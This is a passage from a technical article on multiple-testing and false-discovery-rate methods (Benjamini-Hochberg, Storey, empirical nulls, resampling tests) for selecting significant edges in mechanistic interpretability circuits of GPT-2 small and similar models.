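BH's cut-off is Rq/m, so it becomes more lenient as R, the number of selected edges, grows. The table gives the cut-off for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small at q = 0.05. The last column shows how far from zero an edge's average score must be to meet the cut-off, assuming the average is normally distributed.

| Edges selected | p-value cut-off | Standard errors from zero |
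|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000015 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.000015 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 3.8 |
| 400 | 0.00062 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 3.2 |

The first row's cut-off is also the Bonferroni cut-off, which stays the same however many strong edges there are. If no edge matters for the task, BH usually applies this strict cut-off or one close to it, and selects no edges in 95% of analyses.

If 400 edges matter and the tests detect all of them, BH at q = 0.1 would set a cut-off near 0.0014 and also select about 44 null edges, compared with 1,605 for a fixed 0.05 cut-off. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, compares Bonferroni and BH on real data by testing which of 31 numerical variables help to predict property prices. At the 0.05 level, Bonferroni selected 10 variables and BH selected 17.

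Adding irrelevant candidates has the opposite effect because it raises m without raising R. Suppose the researcher adds ten more edges to the ten-edge example, all with p-values above 0.05. With 20 candidates, the limits rise in steps of 0.0025 instead of 0.005, so BH keeps only the first two edges. It drops the other three it kept before, even though their p-values haven't changed.

The BH cut-off depends on the proportion of strong edges rather than on the size of the model. A model with twice as many edges and twice as many strong ones would have the same BH cut-off, but its Bonferroni cut-off would be half as large. However, circuits don't necessarily grow with the model. Bhaskar and colleagues found a 1,041-edge circuit among CodeLlama-13B's 3.87 million edges. At q = 0.05, the BH cut-off for a list of that length would be about 0.000013, compared with 0.0016 for a list of the same length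 in GPT-2 small.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by excluding in advance any edges that cannot matter, which makes m smaller. In indirect object identification, the clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to the second "John". If the graph has a separate node for each token position, every edge before that point carries the same value in both runs and so has a score of exactly zero.

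Using the scores to narrow down the candidates can break BH's control of the false discovery rate. Suppose no edge in GPT-2 small has any effect, and a researcher runs BH on only the 1,000 edges with the smallest p-values, as if m were 1,000. With independent p-values, the largest of these would be about 1,000/32,491, or 0.031. That is below the last limit of 0.05, so BH would select all 1,000 null edges. A first pass that discards low-scoring edges can cause the same problem if the researcher computes the p-values from the same prompts.

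### Estimating the number of null edges

The FDR is qm₀/m, not q, so BH is stricter than necessary whenever some edges matter. A researcher who knew m₀ could run BH at the level qm/m₀ instead. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, estimates it from the large p-values. Null p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of edges that matter cluster near 0, so most p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5, come from null edges. About a share 1 − λ of all null p-values should lie in that range. The version that Gao (2023), in *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator*, uses is

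estimated m₀ = (1 + number of p-values of at least λ) / (1 − λ)

Running BH with this estimate still controls the FDR at q if the p-values are independent and λ is fixed in advance. In the ten-edge example with λ = 0.5, two p-values are above λ, so the estimate is (2 + 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 6 null edges. BH then runs at 0.05 × 10/6, or about 0.083. This raises the sixth limit to 0.05, so BH also selects the sixth edge.

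Storey's method gains more over BH when a smaller share of the edges is null. Storey simulated 1,000 independent tests, set the p-value cut-off at 0.01, and ran BH at the FDR that Storey's method estimated for that cut-off. When 10% of the hypotheses were null, Storey's method detected 37% of the real effects and BH detected 7%. When 90% were null, Storey's method detected 37% and BH detected 34%.

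Knowing m₀ helps even less when the circuit is sparse. If 400 of GPT-2 small's edges matter, 98.8% are null, and knowing m₀ exactly would raise the level only from 0.1 to 0.101. With λ = 0.5, the estimated null share would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, even if the edges were independent.

The estimate would matter more if many edges outside the circuit had small but real effects. With enough prompts to detect them, the estimated share of null edges might be 50%, and Storey's version would run BH at about twice the original level. Most of the extra edges would be true discoveries, but many would have effects too small to justify including them in a circuit.

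Storey's method also requires choosing a value for λ. In a study of 585 proteins at q = 0.2, Gao found that λ = 0.2 led to 16 discoveries and λ = 0.68, a value chosen from the data, led to 31. Some earlier ways of choosing λ from the data can underestimate m₀ and lose control of the FDR. Gao's method raises λ in steps from q until the estimate of m₀ stops falling. Gao proved that this method controls the FDR for independent p-values.

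The estimate of m₀ can also exceed m, which makes the adaptive procedure stricter than BH (*Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence*, 2007). According to Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, the adaptive procedure usually gains power when few hypotheses are null and loses power when most are. Goeman's closed BH never selects fewer hypotheses than BH and needs no estimate of m₀. When some p-values are much smaller than BH requires, it relaxes the limits for later ones. On a dataset with 7,128 hypotheses, closed BH made 1,275 discoveries at the 0.05 level, compared with 1,249 for BH. The gains are largest when many hypotheses are false, so for a sparse circuit closed BH would probably select about the same edges as BH.

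### What the guarantee covers

Because the FDR is an average, a particular list can contain a larger share of null edges than q, but controlling the FDR does limit how often a list can be much worse. For any proportion c,

P(FDP ≥ c) ≤ FDR / c

At an FDR of 0.1, no more than 20% of analyses can produce a list in which at least half the edges are null. With many independent tests, the actual proportion of null edges usually stays much closer to the average. For the list of about 444 edges in the example above, it would mostly lie between 7% and 13%.

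The average also includes analyses that select nothing, each of which counts as an FDP of zero. Storey points out that among analyses that do select something, the average FDP is controlled only at q/P(R > 0). If BH selects at least one edge in half of all analyses, the average FDP among those could be as high as 2q. If no edge matters, BH at q = 0.05 returns a list in one analysis out of 20, and every edge on that list is false. A short list for a task that may have no circuit therefore warrants more suspicion than an error rate of q would.

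The guarantee also applies only to the whole list, not to any one edge or group of edges on it. In the ten-edge example, the edge with a p-value of 0.024 is much more likely to be null than the one with 0.0002. Selecting part of the list afterwards can be badly misleading. Suppose a researcher tests 100 edges at q = 0.05, of which 90 have overwhelming effects and ten are null. The FDR is only 0.5%, but the 90 strong edges raise the cut-off for the others to about 0.046, so the chance that at least one null edge joins the list is about 37%. If the researcher sets the 90 aside as already known, any new findings left to report are false.

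Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, studied procedures that return several lists and let the researcher choose among them after seeing the data. The versions of BH they analysed offer no useful choice of this kind unless BH rejects every hypothesis.

Other methods bound the number of false discoveries in a particular list, or in every possible subset at once, under their own assumptions about dependence. Hemerik applied two of them to 4,088 genes in bacteria that produce vitamin B2. One selected 103 genes with 95% confidence that at most ten were false discoveries, while Bonferroni selected 53. The other gave bounds that hold simultaneously for all subsets with 95% confidence, including a bound of at least 90 true discoveries among the 100 genes with the smallest p-values. A researcher who wants to examine only the edges into name mover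 heads needs a bound of this second kind.

Finally, BH requires valid p-values: the probability that a null edge gets a p-value of t or less must be at most t. If every null p-value were half as large as it should be, each null edge would be twice as likely to pass any given limit, and the FDR would double.

Barber and Samworth (2026), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, examined a milder problem, in which p-values are valid only on average across the null hypotheses. Some null edges could then have p-values that are too small, as long as those of other null edges are large enough to compensate. For independent p-values, they proved that the FDR is at most 1.93q and found a case where it reaches 7q/6. At q = 0.1, the FDR could therefore exceed 11%, but not 19.3%.

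For circuits, the p-values have to be accurate far out in the tail. On a list of 400 edges from GPT-2 small, the BH cutoff at q = 0.05 is about p = 0.0006. A method that gives correct error rates at the usual 0.05 level may be off by a large factor at that cutoff, especially if it relies on a normal approximation with only 50 prompts.

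## Getting a p-value for an edge from repeated prompts

Circuit discovery methods usually report one average score per edge, but BH needs a p-value. The average is over many scores, one for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, and the spread of those scores shows how far from zero the average could fall by chance.

### Testing whether the mean is zero

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats an edge's score as a random variable whose population mean can only be estimated from a dataset. The zero-effect null hypothesis is that this mean is zero. Three standard tests apply, and none requires extra model runs if the researcher stores the scores separately.

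The t-test divides the sample mean by its standard error:

t = mean / (SD / √n)

where n is the number of pairs and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. If an edge's scores on 100 pairs average 0.02 logits with an SD of 0.05, the standard error is 0.005 and t is 4, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The test assumes that the pairs are independent draws and that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed.

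The sign-flip test replaces the second assumption with symmetry: a null edge must be as likely to score +0.2 as −0.2. Suppose five pairs give scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.3. There are 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these five numbers, and four of them give a total at least as far from zero as 1.3, so the two-sided p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. With more pairs, the researcher tries B random sign patterns instead of all of them and counts the number c that give a total at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is then

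p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

*Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (Ai and Niu, 2026) uses this formula for tests that shuffle data. The formula gives valid p-values at any sample size if the shuffling, or here the flipping, leaves the data's distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis.

The bootstrap draws n pairs with replacement from the original n, computes their mean score, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these means estimates the standard error. To get a p-value, the researcher subtracts the observed mean from every score so that the null hypothesis holds in the data being resampled. The p-value is then the fraction of resampled means at least as far from zero as the observed mean. The bootstrap requires independent pairs and a sample large enough to represent the population, including its rare cases.

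All three tests need signed scores, because averaging absolute values would give every edge a positive mean, even one whose scores are just noise around zero.

All three can fail when an edge has rare large effects. Suppose an edge scores −0.01 on 99% of prompts and +0.99 on the other 1%, perhaps because it responds to one unusual name. Its population mean is zero, so it is null. But 61% of samples of 50 prompts contain no rare case, and in those samples every score is −0.01, so the effect looks perfectly consistent. With 1,000 prompts, the edge still passes a t-test at the BH cut-off for a list of 400 edges (q = 0.05, GPT-2 small) in about 1% of samples, instead of the expected 0.06%.

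### Prompts that share a template

If a generator picks the template and the words at random each time, its prompts are independent draws from that generator, but not from the task in general. Fifteen templates contain only 15 ways of phrasing the situation, however many names a researcher puts into them, and two prompts with the same template tend to produce similar scores.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in a set that varied the wording and the order of the names. The circuits clustered by format. GPT-2 used a different algorithm for prompts like "Mary and John … John" than for prompts like "John and Mary … John".

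Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same dependence on templates for subject–verb agreement. Circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. In one case, they ran a sentence that needs a plural verb through the circuit for a sentence with a different template. The full model gave plural verbs 12 percentage points more probability than singular ones, but that circuit gave singular verbs 22 points more than plural ones.

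A test that ignores templates therefore understates the uncertainty about other wordings. If b prompts share each template and the scores of two such prompts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (b − 1)ρ

With 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, b is about 67. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes the factor 7.6, so the 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 132 independent ones. An edge whose effect averages zero over all possible wordings would then pass the 400-edge BH cut-off about 21% of the time instead of 0.06%.

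A researcher can avoid this by averaging the scores within each template and testing the 15 averages, which treats the templates as the sample. This test has much less power. A sign-flip test on 15 averages has only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 0.00006. At q = 0.05, BH would select no edges in GPT-2 small unless at least 40 had averages with the same sign in all 15 templates.

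Alternatively, a test on prompts from one template is sound as long as its conclusion concerns only that template. Wu and colleagues run circuit discovery separately for each template. Separate tests also detect edges that a pooled test would miss. For example, an edge that raises the logit difference by 0.3 with one order of names and lowers it by 0.3 with the other has a mean effect of zero across both.

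### With enough prompts, nearly every edge is significant

Suppose an edge has a negligible true mean effect of 0.001 logits and its scores have an SD of 0.05. The expected value of the test statistic is

z = 0.001 / (0.05 / √n) = √n / 50

| Prompts | z | p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |

At about 29,000 prompts, the edge reaches the BH cut-off for a list of 400. Wang and colleagues' generator can produce tens of millions of different sentences, so a researcher with a fast scoring method could use 29,000.

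Selecting this edge is a true discovery, because its mean effect isn't zero. But almost every edge in a trained network has a nonzero mean effect, except those that carry identical values on the clean and corrupted prompts. As the number of prompts grows, BH therefore selects close to the whole model, with a false discovery rate near zero.

Evidence suggests that this already happens at ordinary sample sizes. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2 on ten samples of the data. Excluding edges with an average score below a millionth, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. If these were bootstrap samples, an edge with a population mean of zero would have about an 82% chance of changing sign at least once, so at most about one in nine of the included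 edges could have a mean of zero. If the samples were drawn independently, that limit would be lower.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tested for shifts in the attention of 96 heads with 200 examples, and BH at q = 0.05 removed only two of them. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), 47% of the pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 lay at least two standard deviations above a theoretical null, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The paper then switched to a null distribution fitted to other edges, which tests whether an edge stands out from the others rather than whether it has any effect.

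### Requiring a minimum effect

A researcher who wants to test the edge itself can instead use the null hypothesis that its mean effect is at most δ (delta) in absolute value, where δ is the smallest effect worth including in a circuit. The FDR is then the expected share of selected edges whose true mean effect is no larger than δ in absolute value.

The p-value must hold for every effect the null hypothesis allows, so the test uses the hardest case, an edge whose effect is exactly δ. When δ is at least a few standard errors, this is close to a one-sided test on

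z = (|mean| − δ) / standard error

With δ = 0.01, an SD of 0.05 and 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0005. An edge with an average score of 0.012 is four standard errors above δ and passes easily. The edge with an effect of 0.001 is 18 standard errors below δ, and adding prompts would increase that number.

The next table shows the average score an edge needs to meet the BH cut-off for a list of 400 edges in GPT-2 small at q = 0.05. The SD is again 0.05, and the calculation uses the normal approximation.

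| Prompts | Zero-effect null | Minimum-effect null, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0171 | 0.0262 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0116 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

The requirement under the zero-effect null shrinks towards zero, while the one under the minimum-effect null settles at δ.

BH works with these p-values without modification. Edges with effects well below δ get p-values close to 1, which are larger than BH requires for null edges. When the p-values are independent, this can only lower the false discovery rate. However, these large p-values inflate Storey's estimate of the number of null edges. If 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small have p-values above 0.5, Storey's formula with λ = 0.5 estimates about 64,000 null edges, twice the number of edges in the model. The adaptive procedure would then run BH at half the intended level.

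### Is δ the hand-chosen threshold again?

Someone still has to choose δ, which brings back the hand-chosen threshold BH was supposed to replace. There is no statistical reason to prefer 0.01 logits to 0.02. No multiple-testing procedure can remove this choice, because how large an effect must be to belong in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for.

But δ applies to the true effect, whereas an ordinary threshold applies to the measured score. With a threshold of 0.1 logits, an edge with a true effect of 0.09 and a score SD of 0.5 has a measured average above the threshold in 44% of samples of 50 prompts and 26% of samples of 1,000. A minimum-effect test with δ = 0.1 allows for this noise. At the 400-edge cut-off, it requires a measured average of about 0.33 with 50 prompts, 0.15 with 1,000 and 0.105 with 100,000. It also requires a higher average for edges with noisier scores,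 whereas a single threshold is the same for every edge.

The extra caution reduces power when data is scarce. An edge with a true effect of 0.2, twice δ, would pass in only about 4% of samples of 50 prompts but in nearly all samples of 1,000.

With very many prompts, measured scores are so close to the true means that a minimum-effect test and a plain threshold at δ select nearly the same edges, and q hardly affects the result. BH helps most when sampling noise is comparable to the effects of interest, which is common with exact patching because it is too slow for very large samples.

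The test therefore replaces the old threshold with two numbers, δ for the smallest effect that matters and q for the acceptable share of errors among the selected edges. A researcher can fix δ in advance, for example at 1% of the full model's logit difference, and show how the list of selected edges changes with other values of δ. Choosing δ after seeing which edges pass would invalidate the false discovery rate guarantee.

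δ also has a clear meaning only if the scores are measured patching effects. If a gradient method gives an edge an average score of 0.03 but patching it changes the output by 0.005, more prompts will only lower the p-value for an effect above 0.01, even though the actual effect is smaller.

### How small a p-value resampling can produce

Sign-flip and bootstrap tests have a further limitation when a model has many edges. With B random patterns, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so a common choice of 999 gives a minimum of 0.001. With 32,491 edges and q = 0.05, that is within BH's limit for a list of k edges only if

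0.001 ≤ k × 0.05 / 32,491

which means that k must be at least 650. Unless 650 edges reach the smallest possible p-value, or an even larger number come close to it, BH selects nothing. Most circuits are smaller than that. An edge could be 50 standard errors from zero and BH would still leave it out.

| Edges on the shortest list BH should be able to return | Random patterns needed |
|---|---|
| 650 | 999 |
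| 400 | 1,624 |
| 100 | 6,498 |
| 1 | 649,819 |

Leaving out the 1 in the numerator and denominator would allow p-values of zero but break the guarantee. Each null edge has about a 0.001 chance of beating all 999 patterns, so in GPT-2 small about 32 null edges would get a p-value of zero and pass BH at any q.

Once the researcher has stored the scores, a modern graphics processor can easily test many sign patterns. Trying 650,000 patterns on 1,000 scores for each of 32,491 edges takes about 21 trillion multiplications and additions. The researcher also needs at least 21 prompts, because with fewer, even the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be too large to meet the BH limit for a single edge.

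Increasing B is harder for methods that repeat the whole discovery process for every resample. With 100 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and BH would need 6,434 edges with that p-value. With ten, the smallest is 1/11, which exceeds 0.05, so BH could never select anything. The t-test has no such minimum, but its small p-values are only as accurate as the normal approximation in the far tail.

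### How much scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each input for two tasks, indirect object identification and comparing years. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They describe this as a low signal-to-noise ratio that makes it hard to identify stable circuits.

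However, this is not much noise for a test against zero. If c is the ratio of the standard deviation of an edge's effect to its absolute mean, the average effect over n independent prompts is expected to be √n/c standard errors from zero. With 50 prompts, that is about 14 standard errors for c = 0.5 and 7 for c = 1. Either would pass a Bonferroni correction for the whole model. These measurements are further evidence that the zero-effect null is too easy to reject.

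The circuits themselves still varied considerably. Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap versions of each dataset, ran the full EAP-IG process on each, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.56 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B), and 0.67 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

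These averages are hard to interpret because most of the circuits had between 1 and 33 edges. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuit was a single edge, so the index was 1.00. In a seven-edge circuit, replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.75. Newly generated datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrap samples. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the index was 0.88 with new datasets and 0.67 with bootstrap samples. New samples of the same size should vary about as much as bootstrap samples, so the two sets of data probably differed in some other way, such as size.

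Highly significant edges can still move in and out of a circuit, because top-k selection depends on the differences between their scores. Suppose two edges have true effects of 0.030 and 0.029, each with an SD of 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, both are more than 18 standard errors from zero. But the difference between them is less than half its own standard error if their scores are independent, so the weaker edge ranks higher in about a third of samples. If the cut-off falls between them, the circuit from those samples includes the weaker edge and leaves out the stronger one.

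The analyst's choices add to the variation. Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring method, the type of intervention and other settings together and obtained 330 circuits for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A p-value from one fixed set of choices reflects none of this variation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8.

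### Reducing the noise in the scores

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to EAP-IG's formula and propose a replacement, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the source node's output by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. CEAP instead weights the gradient at each step by how much the output changes during that step:

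CEAP score = Σ gₖ · (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)

Here zₖ is the source node's output at step k, gₖ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the target node's input, and the sum runs over all steps.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, one component's output rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, while the gradient in these three stages is 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second component rises steadily by 3 with a gradient of 1/3, so its real effect and both its scores are 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker component first. Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP always ranks components correctly when their effects simply add up, but effects in a full transformer also interact.

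They tested it on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with three tasks. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, found a circuit for each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits, keeping templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, while the two methods were about equally faithful. Less noise between samples gives a test more power, but a CEAP score still approximates the effect of patching an edge.

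### Bootstrapped edge selection

Nikankin and colleagues, a team from the Technion in Israel, came closest to testing individual edges. In their entry to a 2025 competition based on the MIB benchmark, they computed EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples. For each edge, they took the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores and formed the interval

mean ± 1.96 × SD / √10

They kept an edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side. This has the form of a minimum-effect test with the threshold as δ.

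The interval is too narrow, though. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so the standard deviation of the ten scores estimates the standard error directly. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true mean only about 45% of the time, and an edge whose true mean lies exactly at the threshold passes in roughly 28% of samples instead of 2.5%. More bootstrap samples would narrow the interval further without adding information about new prompts.

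On validation data, filtering edges with this method improved the CPR, which is higher for circuits that do the task well, in all six combinations of model and task. But it worsened the CMD, which measures how far circuits depart from the full model, in four of the six. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the CMD rose from 0.041 to 0.097. The team therefore used the filter only for the CPR.

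Nikankin and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues do not correct for multiple testing across edges. Even a correct 95% interval for each edge would not solve the multiple-comparisons problem. Interpretability researchers have used BH, but on much smaller sets of tests. For example, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied it to 18 combinations of model and intervention, and 14 remained significant at the 0.05 level.

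### Stability is a different guarantee

Other methods select edges by how often they reappear. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete prompts at random, rerun circuit discovery on the rest, and keep the edges that appear in more than a chosen share of runs. With high confidence, whether an edge is selected won't change if a limited number of prompts are inserted, deleted or substituted. If the method deletes each prompt with probability 0.9 and requires agreement in more than 90% of runs, the limit is four such changes. A fresh sample would replace every prompt, so this guarantee doesn't bound the share of null edges.

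*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning cut-offs of an attribution graph instead of the prompts and keeps the edges that survive every setting. Parekh notes that the method does not use formal false discovery rate control to choose how much agreement to require. In one run with three settings, the graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, and the consensus had 625. When looser cut-offs only add edges, the consensus is the smallest graph, so the result still depends on the strictest cut-off the researcher included.

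Repeating the extraction protects better against false positives when each run uses new prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping edges that appear in most of several separate extractions. If a null edge has a 5% chance of selection in each of three independent samples, its chance of appearing in at least two is 0.7%. If every edge in GPT-2 small were null, about 236 would still be selected. Bootstrap samples provide less protection because they all come from the same prompts. A null edge that happens to score two standard errors above zero in the original sample will have a positive average in about 98% of its bootstrap samples.

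## Judging an edge against other edges or untrained networks

With enough prompts, testing whether each edge's effect differs from zero selects nearly every edge in a trained network. Requiring a minimum effect δ prevents this, but researchers have to choose δ. They can instead compare an edge with the other edges in its network, or with edges in networks that never learned the task. Both comparisons test whether the edge's effect is unusual relative to those other edges rather than whether it is nonzero.

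### Fitting the null distribution to the bulk of the scores

Statisticians met a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, assumes that each gene is null with probability p₀ and non-null with probability p₁ = 1 − p₀. Each gene has a z-value, the number of standard errors between its measured effect and zero. If null z-values have the density f₀ and non-null ones f₁, all z-values together have the density

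f(z) = p₀f₀(z) + p₁f₁(z)

and a gene with a given z-value is null with probability

P(null | z) = p₀f₀(z) / f(z)

In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, 17 had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where the model predicted 2.68 null genes, so about 16% of the 17 (2.68/17) were probably null. BH makes the same comparison for all genes beyond a cut-off and assumes that p₀, the proportion of genes that are null, is 1.

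In theory, f₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But in a comparison of two hereditary types of breast cancer, the central peak of the z-values was much wider. Efron fits a normal curve to the central peak and uses this curve, called the empirical null, in place of the theoretical distribution. At q = 0.1, BH gave 107 discoveries in the breast cancer data with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null. In an HIV study, where the peak was narrower than in theory, switching to the empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180.

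The fit relies on most z-values near zero coming from null genes. Efron also assumes that at least 90% of genes are null. If many non-null genes have z-values in the central peak, they distort the fitted curve, and BH may miss real effects.

An empirical null treats the many tiny effects in a trained network as background. In an example from Efron, 90% of effects are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, 10% are scattered around 2.5, and none is exactly zero. The empirical null gave nearly the correct probability that a case was uninteresting, meaning its true effect was below 1.5, while the theoretical null was far off.

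Suppose the true mean effects of the background edges in GPT-2 small have a standard deviation of 0.001 logits, and each edge's scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. The background averages over n prompts then have a standard deviation of √(0.001² + 0.05²/n). The table shows the average score an edge needs to meet the BH cut-off for a list of 400 edges at q = 0.05.

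| Prompts | Zero-effect null | Empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0171 | 0.0174 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0034 |

As the number of prompts grows, the effect an edge needs to pass under the empirical null approaches about 3.4 times the spread of the background effects, much as it approaches δ under the minimum-effect test. This minimum comes from the data, but whether an edge passes now depends on the other edges. With a million prompts, an edge with an effect of 0.004 logits passes here but would fail in a model whose background effects were twice as spread out.

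The method works best when few edges stand out. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, studied BH with a normal null fitted to the same data. They proved that when the number of non-null cases is much larger than n/log n, where n is the number of tests, any procedure that works without knowing the true null either exceeds the intended false discovery rate or detects fewer real effects than BH with the true null. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, n/log n is about 3,100, and a circuit of 400 edges is well below this. However, the theorem gives only an order of magnitude and assumes that the scores are independent.

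### Scoring edges from the weights alone

*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, by Richard Zhe Wang, applies BH with an empirical null to the connections between attention heads. It scores each connection by how well the directions that one head writes to in the residual stream match those that a later head reads from, and it uses no prompts.

If W is the first head's write matrix and R the second head's read matrix, their coupling coefficient is

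C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced for pairs of heads. Most matrices act more strongly in some directions than in others. Let rₖ be the share of the reader's squared weight on its direction k, wₗ the share of the writer's on its direction l, and θₖₗ the angle between the two directions. Then

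C² = Σ rₖ wₗ cos²θₖₗ

where the sum runs over all pairs of directions. Suppose the reader has 80% of its weight on one direction and 20% on another at right angles to it. A writer with 90% and 10% on the same directions gives C² = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the writer's shares were the other way round, C² would be 0.26.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the writer is in an earlier layer than the reader. Each pair has separate scores for the reader's query, key and value inputs, which gives 28,512 candidate edges. These are the model's head-to-head edges, out of 32,491 edges in total.

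A high coupling means that the second head could read much of what the first one writes. It doesn't show that this happens on any particular prompt or affects the output, and Richard Wang describes the map as showing potential connectivity, not traffic. A pair with low coupling may still matter, because C averages over all directions and important information could pass through a direction with little weight. So a false discovery in this study is an edge without exceptional coupling, and such an edge may still have a patching effect.

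### Chance alignment as the null

The first null distribution in the study assumes that the two heads' directions match only by chance. It describes what would happen to C² if someone rotated the writer's directions at random while keeping their weights. The mean of C² over all rotations is exactly 1/d, where d = 768 is the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The variance also has an exact formula:

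Var(C²) = [2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2))] × (Σ rₖ² − 1/d) × (Σ wₗ² − 1/d)

A pair's z-score is then (C² − 1/d) / √Var(C²). The table shows how many pairs in GPT-2 small are at least two standard deviations from chance.

| Reader's input | z of 2 or more | z of −2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

In a randomly initialised network of the same shape, the figure is about 2% on each side. The middle column averages 47%, so Richard Wang rejected this null as a selection rule.

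Many pairs are significant partly because random rotations barely change C², so even small departures from the null are highly significant, as they would be in a test on a million prompts. For one pair of heads in the study, no overlap (C² = 0) would give a z-score of −36. One standard deviation is therefore 1/36 of the chance level, and a C² only about 6% above chance would give a z-score of 2. The pair's actual C² is about 1.4 times the chance level, which gives a z-score of 15.7.

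### Selecting edges that stand out

The study selects edges by comparing each one with others of the same kind. It divides the candidates into 33 strata by the reader's input and the number of layers between the two heads. *Rejoinder* (Efron, 2008) warns that the cases an investigator supplies don't always belong in the same test. Stratifying is consistent with that warning, but it means that one edge can pass while another with the same coupling fails because the distance between its heads is different.

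Within each stratum, the new score is

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the couplings from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the couplings are normally distributed.

Suppose a stratum contains couplings of 0.030, 0.032, 0.035, 0.037 and 0.060. The median is 0.035 and the MAD is 0.003, so the largest coupling gets a z-score of 5.6. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, its z-score would be only 1.7, because the outlier inflates both.

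The study converts each z-score to a one-sided p-value and runs BH at q = 0.05 separately for key, query and value inputs. This selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. The resulting cut-offs are between 2.8 and 3.2 standard deviations above the median.

The number of edges kept depends on how the researcher estimates the spread. Using the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) leaves 987 edges, all but one of them among the original 1,051. Using the mean and standard deviation removes 61% of the original edges, leaving about 410. Richard Wang attributes this larger loss to strong edges, which inflate the estimated standard deviation by up to a factor of five.

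That is a good reason to prefer the robust estimates if the strong edges are a separate group. But the close agreement between the MAD and the interquartile range doesn't show that the strong edges are separate. Both measure the spread of the middle half of the couplings, and calculating p-values from either one assumes that a normal curve continues into the tail.

### Are at most 5% of the edges false?

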